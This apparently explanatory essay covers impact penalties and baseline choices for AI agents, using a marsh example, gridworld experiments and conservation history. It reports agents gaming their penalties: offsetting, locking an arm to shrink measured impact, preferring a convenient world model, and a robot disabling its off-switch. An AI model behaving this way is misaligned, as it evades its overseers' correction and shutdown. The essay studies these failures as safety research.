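Fidelity forbids deceiving wild animals or betraying their trust, as hunters, trappers and anglers do for a living or for fun. Restitutive justice requires amends for wrongs already done. Hettinger's *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, a set of teaching notes, explains that the amends should be proportional to the harm, so a lumber company may owe more than a software company. Nearly everyone in a modern society has gained from the destruction of other organisms and so owes some support for preserving and restoring wild land.

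Of the four rules, only restitution plainly demands action, and that action may interfere a good deal, such as by flooding a field that used to be marsh. The rule is still agent-relative, since people owe amends for what they did or profited from. If the agent's boat leaks oil, the agent should clean it up, but it has no such duty towards oil that seeps naturally from the ground. The objective would again need a record of who caused what.

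Taylor knows that people can't live without harming other organisms. Under minimum wrong, one of his principles for such conflicts, people who build a library or a highway must do so in the way that does the fewest wrongs to other organisms, for example by felling as few trees as possible, and then make restitution. This is close to an impact penalty that counts only the builder's own damage. But Taylor also forbids purely exploitative acts, such as killing elephants for ivory piano keys. A penalty with a fixed weight can't express that ban, because a high enough price for the keys would outweigh the penalty, whatever its weight.

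It is less clear whether Taylor's premises support the hands-off rule. Hettinger asks whether a theory about individuals can justify the rule, or whether it needs respect for whole natural systems. Letting a heron eat a frog is not obviously a way of respecting the frog. Requiring the agent only to restrain itself does have a practical advantage, though it is not the reason Taylor gives. The agent doesn't have to take sides whenever one organism eats another, as it would if it had to protect every organism's good.

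The hands-off rule also offers little guidance on the nature that people live with. In Taylor's ideal world, people pursue their own lives while only natural processes harm wild communities, and people and wild animals take turns where they can't have separate areas. Evans objects that this contradicts Taylor's starting point, that humans belong to the community of life "in the same sense and on the same terms" as other organisms. Evans also asks how anyone would keep deer out of farmland. Hedgerows, gardens and fished rivers are full of other species, and the people who use them interfere every day. A robot that mows a roadside verge needs instructions on how and when to cut, which a rule against cutting doesn't provide.

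### Why not break a rule once to prevent five breaches?

An agent that must only restrain itself would not interfere by putting up one fence, even to prevent five intrusions by others. This seems odd, because if interference is bad, five intrusions seem worse than one fence. *Deontology*, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, faces the same problem. Deontologists think it wrong to violate one person's right even to prevent several violations of the same right. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) describes the paradox of deontology, which is that if everyone's rights matter equally, we should apparently minimise the number of violations.

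The usual reply is that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. The walkers are responsible for their intrusions, and the agent for its fence. But suppose someone could kill one person to prevent five killings, and rightly refuses. A bystander who cares about all six might still wish that the person had killed the one, which makes the refusal look like a concern for one's own innocence. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* rejects this difference between what the agent and the bystander should prefer.

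A designer is a bystander who decides what the agent will do. If the designer cares only about the number of intrusions, the agent's special responsibility gives no reason to build a restrained agent instead of a guardian. The falconer case suggests that if the machine's fence is the designer's doing, the designer is responsible for it too, so the agent-relative reason applies to the designer.

Other replies are based on the victims. Steuwer bases the constraint on the relation between an agent and the people the agent would wrong. Bruns (2021) appeals to people's moral standing, which is supposed to take priority over the moral significance of what happens to them, and considers the resulting theory agent-neutral. Hammerton thinks no form of deontology can be agent-neutral.

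These arguments don't easily apply to the marsh. They were made for cases in which one person suffers so that others don't, whereas the fence damages the same marsh it protects. Building the fence is more like surgery, where one cut spares the patient worse wounds. A patient can consent to the cut and a marsh can't, but that seems a weak reason to prefer five intrusions to the fence.

A better reason for restraint is that agents make mistakes. The fence is certain, but the five intrusions are only predicted. If each has probability p, the guardian builds the fence whenever 5p is greater than 1, which means whenever it thinks each intrusion is more than 20% likely. An overconfident guardian will put fences through marshes that nobody was going to visit. The restrained agent won't build on a bad forecast, because its objective ignores what other people will do, but for the same reason it won't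 build on a good one.

### The wildness creator

The most thorough guardian in the conservation literature is the "wildness creator", a thought experiment in *Designing Autonomy* by Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017). They observe that keeping places wild increasingly takes intensive human work, such as reseeding and killing invasive species. Machines already do a little of this work. Cantrell, Martin and Ellis ask whether a deep-learning system could sustain the autonomy of a site's nonhuman processes without direct human intervention.

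Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, a review of the proposal, quotes a specification for a system that would control physical infrastructure that senses and alters the environment and interacts with organisms. The system would strengthen nonhuman influences while "countering all forms of human influence". It would learn which methods worked best instead of being programmed with them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Yong suggests that it might block out artificial light and noise, destroy litter, redirect water or send drones to cull invasive species.

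The attraction is that people can't seem to stop curating nature. Ellis told Yong that even well-meaning managers end up shaping a place to fit what their culture values. One of his examples was a robot that Australian scientists built to find crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by injection. The starfish eats coral, but it is native to the reef and goes through natural outbreaks. A learning system might find ways of looking after a place that no human would think of, much as AlphaGo found new moves in the board game Go.

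AlphaGo's designers didn't have to argue about what counts as winning, but conservation has many possible goals, and they conflict. The review lists several, including protecting rare species, keeping common ones abundant, maximising the services an ecosystem provides to people, and maintaining a particular set of species. If one species started to crowd out the others, a system aiming for a stable community might cull it or lower its fertility, while one aiming for autonomy should presumably let it spread. The review contrasts the wildness creator with a driverless car, which has a clear destination and clear rules of the road.

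"Countering all forms of human influence" is not a neutral goal either. The guardian in the fence example counted its own fence as one interference, but the wildness creator's specification names only human influence and leaves open whether the system's own pumps and drones count as human. If they don't, the system can stop everyone else from managing the site and then manage it without limit. It could install twenty pumps to cancel the effect of one ditch and still have a perfect score. If they do count, since people built them, the system has to counter itself and might do best by switching off.

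According to the review, species would also adapt to the wildness creator while it adapts to them, just as fish populations under heavy fishing have evolved to mature at different ages and sizes. Some might evolve ways to make it change their surroundings for them. If it watered plants that looked dry, for example, plants that wilted early would get more water and leave more offspring. After enough generations, the machine's sensors would have partly shaped the site's plants, contrary to the scheme's aim of minimal interference.

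Galaz and Mouazen (2017), in *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, replied that choosing among conservation goals is a matter of values. Their demand for transparency is reasonable, because a system that learns its own strategies could encode a choice between heron and frog in millions of numerical settings, where the people affected couldn't find or dispute it. Martin had made a related complaint about conservation without AI, that managers present decisions about which species may live in a place as purely technical when they are social and political. Ellis, Cantrell and Martin (2017) answered Galaz and Mouazen in a one-page letter, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*.

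None of the three had recommended building the machine. Cantrell told Yong that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and said, "that's not the direction I want to see us going". Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, objected even to thinking in that direction. Conservationists have learned that protection works only when people care for their land and its animals, and Higgs called the wildness creator a denial of that lesson.

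### When the interference is people, or other owls

Governments have acted as guardians of natural areas for more than a century, and to remove human influence they have often removed the people who lived there. In the 1970s the government of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo expelled about 6,000 Batwa, a forest people, to make way for Kahuzi-Biega National Park. In a decision published in 2024, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that the state had violated their rights. Botswana moved San families out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, and in 2006 its High Court ruled that the government had dispossessed them unlawfully. Such removals are easier to defend to people who imagine the land used to be empty.

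A guardian would reach the same decision by counting acts of interference. A family that gathers food, cuts wood and lights fires might interfere with a forest several hundred times a year, while evicting them is one act that may not count as interference with nature at all. A designer could add a large penalty for harming people, but would then have to decide how much to penalize the loss of a home, and the agent would still look for gentler ways to make the family leave. An agent that must only restrain itself has no reason to evict anyone, but it also has no reason to stop a poacher.

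The barred owl makes the case for a guardian that also stops others look stronger, although stopping the barred owl means killing many of them. Barred owls come from eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century, possibly because settlers planted trees and suppressed fires on the Great Plains. In the forests of the Pacific coast they drive out the smaller northern spotted owl, which had already lost much of its habitat to logging. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. Animal welfare groups sued. In October 2025 the Senate voted down a resolution to overturn the plan.

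Shooting barred owls seems to protect spotted owls, at least while it continues. When federal scientists tested it at five sites, spotted owl populations shrank by about 0.2% a year where they removed barred owls and by about 12% a year where they didn't. At those rates, 1,000 spotted owls would become about 980 after ten years with shooting and about 275 without. So if people left the barred owls alone, the region would probably lose most of its spotted owls.

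Taylor's rules conflict here. Each barred owl has the same inherent worth as each spotted owl, so non-maleficence counts heavily against the plan, and non-interference forbids managing the contest between them. But people cut down the spotted owls' forest and may have helped barred owls cross the plains, so they owe the spotted owls restitution. It is hard to say whether killing members of one species can be restitution to another, and a guardian's objective doesn't address that question. Under that objective, a decision about hundreds of thousands of animals depends only on whether the barred owl's arrival counts as human interference, and so on why some trees grew in Nebraska. If the arrival was interference, the agent should treat the birds as intruders and remove them; otherwise, it should leave them alone.

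These cases suggest keeping any duty to stop others out of the impact penalty. A general instruction to minimise interference leaves the agent to decide who is interfering and what to do about them. If an agency wants its agent to deter poachers or count barred owls, it can make that part of the task, with stated limits and an official who answers for the results. The penalty can then apply to the agent's own conduct during the task.

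### Respect for what one did not make

In the essay on "green", Carlsmith tries to describe the attitude behind such restraint without turning it into a rule. The main example is a giant, ancient redwood that somebody casually cuts down for lumber. Carlsmith finds this repugnant and traces the reaction to a kind of respect owed to something that people did not make and have not mastered. Other explanations fit the reaction less well. The tree might hold the secret of a vaccine, other people might love it, or a whole community of animals might depend on it, but none of this is what comes to mind in front of the tree. Carlsmith also doesn't think the tree is conscious, and finds talk of its rights strained.

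This respect seems to apply primarily to the person with the chainsaw. Carlsmith's model for it is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who lets the rain fall on him while other wizards send it elsewhere by magic. But Ogion is not perfectly restrained, since he once calmed a mountain to prevent an earthquake.

Carlsmith contrasts this with a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a wizard warns that a Lord of Dark will destroy the balance of nature. The Lord of Dark replies that there is no balance, and that wizards use the word when they don't want to bother helping the sick and the poor. The hero is persuaded and helps him take over the world. Carlsmith sympathizes with the complaint, but is alarmed that the remedy gives unlimited power to one well-meaning person who answers to nobody. The same worry applies to a guardian of nature, because stopping all interference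 would require control over everyone who might interfere, and the guardian could get more of that control as it became more capable.

Critics of the attitude say it excuses too much. Nature is full of animals that starve or are eaten alive, and a person who won't interfere with death needs to explain why curing cancer is acceptable. Carlsmith shares some of these doubts and thinks the attitude often leads to timid hopes for the future. Some readers go further and treat being drawn to the redwood as a mere preference, which gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share it. Others defend the attitude as a useful habit for people who can't foresee what a change will break.

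That last defence would make respect a form of caution, which an agent that understood the forest well enough could do without. Carlsmith resists this, suspecting that people with great knowledge and power may need the attitude more than others do. But his essay does not define respect precisely enough to score, and he admits that a tree's size, age and charisma affect the feeling, so an agent trained on it might spare the redwoods but scrape off the moss.

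## Baselines an agent can compute

A penalty on the agent's own conduct has to separate changes the agent caused from those that would have happened anyway. The baseline does this, and researchers mostly choose among three. Let s₀ be the state of the world when someone switches the agent on, and sₜ the state t steps later. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the no-op for one step.

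| Baseline | State compared with sₜ | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | A record of how things were |
| Inaction | Nᵗ(s₀), which is N applied t times from the start | A simulation of the whole period without its actions |
| Stepwise inaction | N(sₜ₋₁) | A prediction one step ahead from the previous state |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline and connected each of the three baselines to an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody has already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent's actions.

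### Scoring the marsh

In the marsh example, the agent finds 100 nesting pairs, and 90 would remain without it. Let the deviation be the difference in nesting pairs, and let λ be 1.

| What the agent does | Pairs left | Task reward | Score against starting state (100) | Score against inaction (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | 80 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Takes the long route | 90 | 45 | 35 | **45** |
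| Takes the long route and pumps in water | 100 | 40 | **40** | 30 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes over the marsh's water supply to prevent a loss it had no part in. This is the interference incentive, and adjusting λ doesn't remove it. The short route scores best when λ is below 0.5 and the pumps score best when it is above 0.5, but the long route never beats both. With the inaction baseline, the long route scores best whenever λ is above 0.5. If choosing a route counts as a single step, the stepwise baseline gives the same scores as the inaction baseline, because both simulate doing nothing from the same moment.

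*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) turns this idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the penalty, and checks whether doing nothing is still the best policy. If another policy scores higher, there is an interference incentive. In the marsh, an idle agent scores −10 against the starting state and an agent that only pumps scores 0, so the starting-state baseline fails. The idle agent scores 0 against the inaction baseline, which is the highest possible score, so that baseline passes.

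The inaction baseline includes the loss of ten pairs whatever the cause, even a neighbour's ditch. Krakovna and colleagues defend this in the 2020 paper, arguing that the default course of events can be bad, but what the agent didn't cause isn't a side effect of its actions.

### Simulating a marsh the agent never entered

The inaction baseline depends on a history that never took place. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to compare the world with one in which nobody had turned the AI on, and they suggested a way to make that history definite. The start signal would travel along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then compare the futures it expects if the signal arrives and if it fails. They would also seal the AI in a box, so that people outside behave the same way in both cases. They acknowledge the difficulty that people whose machine fails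 to start will probably try again.

Later work mostly replaced the baseline in which the agent is never turned on with one in which it is on but does nothing (a no-op), because that is easier to simulate. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. A machine parked in the reeds might keep birds off the nearest nests, and a no-op baseline would treat those nests as lost whatever the machine did.

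Small causes can also have large effects. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice, who wins a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this high impact, since any number of trifles could have swung the result. But comparing the actual history with one simulated history would show a different winner in each. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a world like that, nearly every ordinary action brings a large penalty. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer lowers λ so far that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. The problem is worse for an agent that forecasts better, because it foresees more of the differences.

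To fix this, they suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. If Alice's chance of winning was about even with or without the breakfast, the deviation is close to zero. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had built a penalty this way.

The baseline should also include the same chance events as the actual outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a storm that would leave 50 pairs in the marsh instead of 90. The average outcome without the agent is 86 pairs. If the storm comes and the agent uses that average as its baseline, it finds a deviation of 36 pairs even though it has done nothing, which gives it a reason to start pumping. If the baseline included the storm, the deviation would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a 2020 paper, using the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking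 over a vase. A programmer can rerun a simulated world with the same random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

Comparing one forecast with another also avoids the storm problem, because an idle agent's forecast is the same as the baseline's. But such a penalty can miss cases where the agent prevents losses in some years and causes equal losses in others. If the agent saved 40 pairs whenever a storm came and destroyed 40 in an equally rare kind of calm year, the chances of ending with 90 or 50 pairs would be the same as before.

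All of these comparisons depend on the accuracy of the agent's model of the world, and Naiff and Goel add that the agent benefits from a model that lowers its penalty. If the agent came to believe that the marsh would have fallen to 80 pairs anyway, the short route would carry no penalty and score the full 50.

### Repairing the bank and reopening it

The inaction baseline fails when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose the bank that holds water in the marsh has broken. The 100 pairs will fall to 60 this season if nobody repairs it, or to 90 if somebody does. The agency gives the agent 50 points on the day it finishes the repair.

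The inaction baseline is now 60 pairs. An agent that repairs the bank and leaves it alone ends the season 30 pairs away from the baseline, so it scores 20. An agent that repairs the bank, collects its 50 points and then digs the bank open again, which is called offsetting, ends with 60 pairs, no deviation and a score of 50. If the penalty applies again each season, the agent that leaves the repaired bank alone has a total of −10 after two seasons, and would have done better never to touch the bank.

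The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to reopen the bank after repairing it. This baseline penalizes each act once, by comparing it with not doing that act. If the agent can foresee the season's bird count, repairing the bank brings a penalty of 30, and reopening it brings another 30, because by then the default is a repaired bank.

| Baseline | Repairs the bank and leaves it | Repairs the bank and reopens it |
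|---|---|---|
| Starting state (100 pairs) | **40** | 10 |
| Inaction (60 pairs) | 20 | **50** |
| Stepwise inaction | **20** | −10 |

Offsetting gets more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel point out that people make decisions based on a change once it has happened, so reversing it years later may do severe harm. If a farmer had built a barn behind the repaired bank, reopening the bank would flood the barn. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent compare its plan with inaction over a limited window. The agent would then have a reason to undo its recent changes but not old ones, though it would also ignore any damage that appeared after the window ended.

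### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for both faults in *gridworlds*, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The agent then has the rest of the 20-step episode to leave the vase alone or put it back on the belt.

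The researchers combined each of the three baselines with several deviation measures, including relative reachability, which counts the states the agent can no longer easily reach. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored behaviour on a scale hidden from the agent, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interfering or offsetting.

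In the sushi world, every penalty with an inaction or stepwise baseline scored near 1. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and a similar measure scored 0. The agent took the dish away because no state that includes the sushi can be reached once the person eats it. With one cruder measure, the agent left the sushi alone because the penalty had no influence. That measure checks only whether the agent can return to the exact starting state, which was impossible whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

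The vase world reversed the result. The starting-state baseline did well, and so did the stepwise baseline with every measure. With the inaction baseline, most measures led to offsetting, in which the agent put the vase back on the belt to break. The exceptions were mainly measures that penalise only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so those agents had no penalty to offset.

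Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. So these experiments show that a badly chosen baseline can create a fault in an agent that would otherwise have behaved quite well, not that penalties prevent damage. The zeros are convincing because the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the best one. The scores near 1 overstate how well the agents would do in practice, because the researchers chose the weight using the hidden scale, which a real-world designer wouldn't have, and the agents had a perfect model of what the no-op would do.

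Turner and colleagues got matching results with their own code. Their agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, the one with an inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt, and the one with a stepwise baseline passed all five tests. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the sushi world with an agent that earned extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable. It interfered in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a small neural network estimated the extra reward, adding a baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. These agents learned what the no-op does by trying it, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried it. That assumption works in a room with one conveyor belt, but it would be a poor one in a tidal marsh, where much changes without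 the agent doing anything.

### Damage that arrives later

The simplest stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes more than one step to appear. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, so there is little to penalise. After that, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. Similarly, an agent in the marsh could open a sluice without penalty if the nests took a week to flood.

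The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates two futures, one in which it acts and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start of the step. It compares the two at each later step k. In the simplest version, with γ between 0 and 1 as before and d for the deviation:

penalty = λ(1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ × d(Nᵏ(sₜ), Nᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose opening the sluice causes a permanent loss of ten pairs that begins two steps later. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the penalty is 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. If the loss begins after 20 steps, the penalty is only 1.2. Slow damage, which is common in ecology, therefore adds little to the penalty unless γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for the later loss is 8.2, but the agent has to simulate much further ahead. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is easier to compute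 but misses any effects after that step.

They also found a case where the rollout was essential. A robot would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. When it compared outcomes only one step ahead, it disabled the switch. It could have waited one step and still disabled the switch on the next, so acting at once seemed to change almost nothing. With rollouts, the robot compared staying on with being off, found a large difference and left the switch alone.

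A rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing after its current action, which can be badly wrong. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and can't plan its landing within the simulation. Similarly, an agent that opened a sluice to let its boat through would be penalized for flooding a marsh in the rollout, even if it intended to close the sluice a minute later.

### A door that should be closed again

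The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes an agent that has to go to the store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

Suppose breaking the vase loses the agent 10 points and closing the door loses it 1 point for the time taken. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, because in the simulated future the door stays open and the vase breaks. It loses these points whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door would only lose the agent another point, and it leaves the door open. In the inaction baseline, the agent stays at home with the door shut and the vase doesn't break. The agent therefore loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if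 it closes it, so it closes the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020, the name under which Krakovna posts) gives a higher-stakes example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. With the stepwise baseline, the car receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. Braking at the light doesn't reduce that penalty, and would probably add another for departing from the default.

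Closing the door and reopening the bank are both offsetting, because each undoes something the agent did earlier. People want the first and not the second because the repaired bank was the purpose of the job, while the open door was only a means. Lindner and colleagues make roughly this distinction. Neither baseline contains information about purposes, so the inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline discourages both. A designer who wants to penalise delayed damage reliably must therefore accept some unwanted offsetting or get information about purposes from another source.

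### Where the missing information could come from

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline, run from the start, although their earlier experiments had favoured the stepwise one. They proposed to prevent unwanted offsetting by giving the agent the task reward in every state where the task remains done. If the agency gives 50 points for each season in which the bank holds, the agent gets 20 a season after the penalty of 30, and nothing if it reopens the bank. Using the task reward for this seems reasonable, since designers can usually describe the task better than everything outside it.

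Lindner and colleagues identify three drawbacks. A reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with the finished state. In the marsh, a reward under 30 points a season fails to protect the bank, and one above 30 will outweigh some other damage. Many tasks, such as taking water readings all year, have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after the job is done also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

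For tasks with occasional rewards, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. Once the agency has rewarded the agent for the repair, the baseline is a marsh with a sound bank and 90 pairs, so reopening the bank brings a penalty of 30. The agent needs a rollout at each restart to catch damage already under way. The method also fails if the designer gives small rewards for progress, because an agent that earned a reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step, which is the same as using the stepwise baseline.

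Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify the consequences of the task. The agent could then undo anything except what follows from reaching the goal. For the bank, somebody would have to draw a graph showing that the 30 extra pairs follow from the repair. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

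Another drawback of the inaction baseline is that its penalty, like the reward for provenance, is non-Markovian, because it depends on how long the agent has been running. Vika proposes either comparing with one state drawn at random from the simulated idle period or calculating one penalty at the start for the agent's entire plan. The second option requires a model of everything the agent might do, not only of what happens when it waits.

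Researchers have not settled on the 2020 recommendation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for the original reason, that it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction.

### An agent that locks its own arm

In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong also objected that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later.

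For example, suppose the marsh agent's penalty measures changes in how quickly it could open the main sluice, whether or not it wants to. The direct path to the water gauges passes the sluice wheel, so each step towards the wheel means the agent could open the sluice sooner, which brings a penalty. A long detour would avoid the penalty. But suppose the agent can lock its own arm for an hour, which lowers its score only slightly. Walking past the wheel then doesn't change how soon it could open the sluice, so it takes the direct path with almost no penalty. The agent was never going to touch the wheel, and locked its arm only to change the hypothetical action on which the penalty depends.

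Switching to another baseline doesn't solve this, because the same trick can work whether the baseline is the starting state or inaction. The trick works because the deviation measure depends on what the agent could achieve. A penalty that only counts nesting pairs is safe from it, since locking an arm doesn't change the number of birds. A designer could also treat the locked arm as part of the state of the world, which would make the agent formally consistent, but it would still lock its arm.

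A robot with a locked arm beside a sluice may be fine, but an agent could use similar tricks to reduce its measured impact without reducing its real impact.

### When doing nothing crashes the car

Both inaction baselines need a no-op that makes sense as a default. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that running the inaction baseline from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, because the car is already moving at s₀.

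Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, and that its only purpose is to filter out outcomes the agent didn't cause. The two views give much the same answer for a robot installing gauges, but in the car example Lindner and colleagues have the better case. An agent that lets go of the wheel while driving has caused the crash, so the baseline shouldn't filter it out.

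A designer can replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road. This solves the coffee problem, but an expert has to write such a default for each kind of task, which takes time and isn't always possible. It also puts a judgement about good driving into the part of the objective that was meant to make such judgements unnecessary. Alex Turner, replying to Vika's post, suggested training a deliberately simple policy to stand in for normal behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is how well an agent would do if it always handed over. For a car, this would mean giving the wheel back to a person, which works only if that person is awake.

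Recent work tends to require someone to specify the default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the risk of harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from an existing policy. In medicine, the comparison might be between surgery and a less invasive treatment. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the side effects of software agents, writes the no-op for each situation into a contract so that the operator can't see the charge first and then choose the default that minimizes it.

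Such a contract prevents that form of cheating, but the parties still have to agree on the default. For the marsh, they would have to decide before the season began whether "nothing" meant an idle machine in the reeds or no machine at all. If the pumps were already running, they would also have to decide whether "nothing" meant leaving them on.

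## Baselines conservationists have used, and how they failed

The default in such a contract is a baseline, and conservation agencies have been choosing baselines since at least the 1960s. They have compared parks with their condition when Europeans first saw them, forests with centuries of past variation, and threatened habitat with forecasts of its destruction. Fisheries scientists have compared fish stocks with those they knew when they were young. Each choice went wrong in ways that have since been documented. None of these people were thinking about AI agents, so the comparisons with agents below are interpretations.

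### Parks as Europeans first found them

In 1963 a board of scientists led by A. Starker Leopold advised the US government on wildlife in its national parks. The National Park Service's *Wildlife Management in the National Parks*, better known as the Leopold Report, sets out the board's goal of keeping each park's plants and animals as nearly as possible in the condition that white visitors first saw, and recreating that condition where it had been lost. The board wrote that a park should be "a vignette of primitive America".

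This is a starting-state baseline set centuries in the past. The board had good reason not to use the parks as they were in 1963. Most had gone through logging, grazing, hunting and predator control, and were then protected from fire and insects, which the board thought equally unnatural. A 1963 baseline would have preserved that damage. Visitors to Grand Teton National Park drove across Antelope Flats without seeing any antelope, and the board complained that nobody seemed to ask why.

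The board knew that managers could never fully reach the goal. An eastern hardwood forest can grow back, but without its chestnuts or its huge flocks of pigeons. So the board settled for "a reasonable illusion of primitive America". Such an illusion would satisfy Elliot's John, who takes a replanted strip mine for untouched forest. An agent with this baseline would never finish its work either, because the park's deviation from the baseline could not fall to zero, and any intervention that brought the park slightly closer to the old condition would improve the agent's score.

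The rule also gives different dates in different places. Hernando de Soto's expedition had reached the Southeast by 1539, but the board's evidence about the Sierra Nevada came from the diaries of gold seekers who crossed it three centuries later. The land changed greatly in those three centuries, largely because of what happened to the people living on it.

### The people who were already there

The geographer William Denevan, in *The Pristine Myth* (1992), estimates that about 54 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, give or take 20%. By 1650 the population had fallen to about 5.6 million, mostly because of Old World diseases. Before the collapse, people had cleared fields, burned undergrowth, enlarged grasslands and built roads and earthworks across both continents. Afterwards, forest grew over much of this. Columbus's son Ferdinand described the Caribbean coast of Panama in 1502–03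 as full of houses and fields, with few trees. In 1681 another traveller found most of it forested and unpopulated. In Virginia, Captain John Smith described open groves in 1624 on land where soldiers struggled through tangled brush in 1864.

Denevan concludes that the landscape of 1750 was more "pristine" than that of 1492. The familiar descriptions of an empty wilderness come mostly from 1750 to 1850, when Europeans began to explore the interior. A park manager who follows the 1963 rule may therefore be preserving as natural a grove that people kept open by burning, or a forest that grew up after those people died.

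Researchers still dispute how much people had changed the land. Denevan cites the ecologist Emily Russell, who found no strong evidence that Native Americans deliberately burned large areas of the Northeast, but he replies that sediments there contain the most charcoal where the most people lived. Thomas Vale, another geographer, attacked what he called "the myth of the humanized landscape", especially in the western United States. The disagreement matters to a manager deciding how open a particular forest should be, but it doesn't support the idea that the continent was uninhabited.

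*People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) estimates where people lived and used land at 60 dates from 10,000 BCE to 2017. It divides the land outside Antarctica into about 1.4 million hexagons of 96 square kilometres each and classifies each one using a model of past population and land use. By these estimates, people already inhabited 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BCE, and only about 17% had no sign of habitation or use at any time. Of the land now in protected areas, 36.4% was uninhabited in 10,000 BCE.

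These figures depend heavily on the model. The new version estimates that 27.5% of land was uninhabited in 10,000 BCE, but an earlier version gave 82% for 6000 BCE, four thousand years later. The model also stops counting a hexagon as wild as soon as anyone lives in it, so the figures show where people lived rather than how much they altered the land. Ellis and colleagues think the model still overstates how much land was uninhabited, because it misses people who used land seasonally. Even if they are wrong, a designer can't assume that land without visible buildings has no human history.

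The historian William Cronon (1995), in *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature*, describes what this assumption did to the people who lived on the land. The movement to create American parks followed the last wars against Native Americans, and the government moved the inhabitants of future parks onto reservations. Tourists could then enjoy land that was "uninhabited as never before in the human history of the place". The Blackfeet gave up the land that became Glacier National Park on condition that they could keep hunting there, but in 1995 they were still being accused of poaching. Cronon supports protecting large tracts of wild land, but he objects to a standard that counts land as natural only if no people are there.

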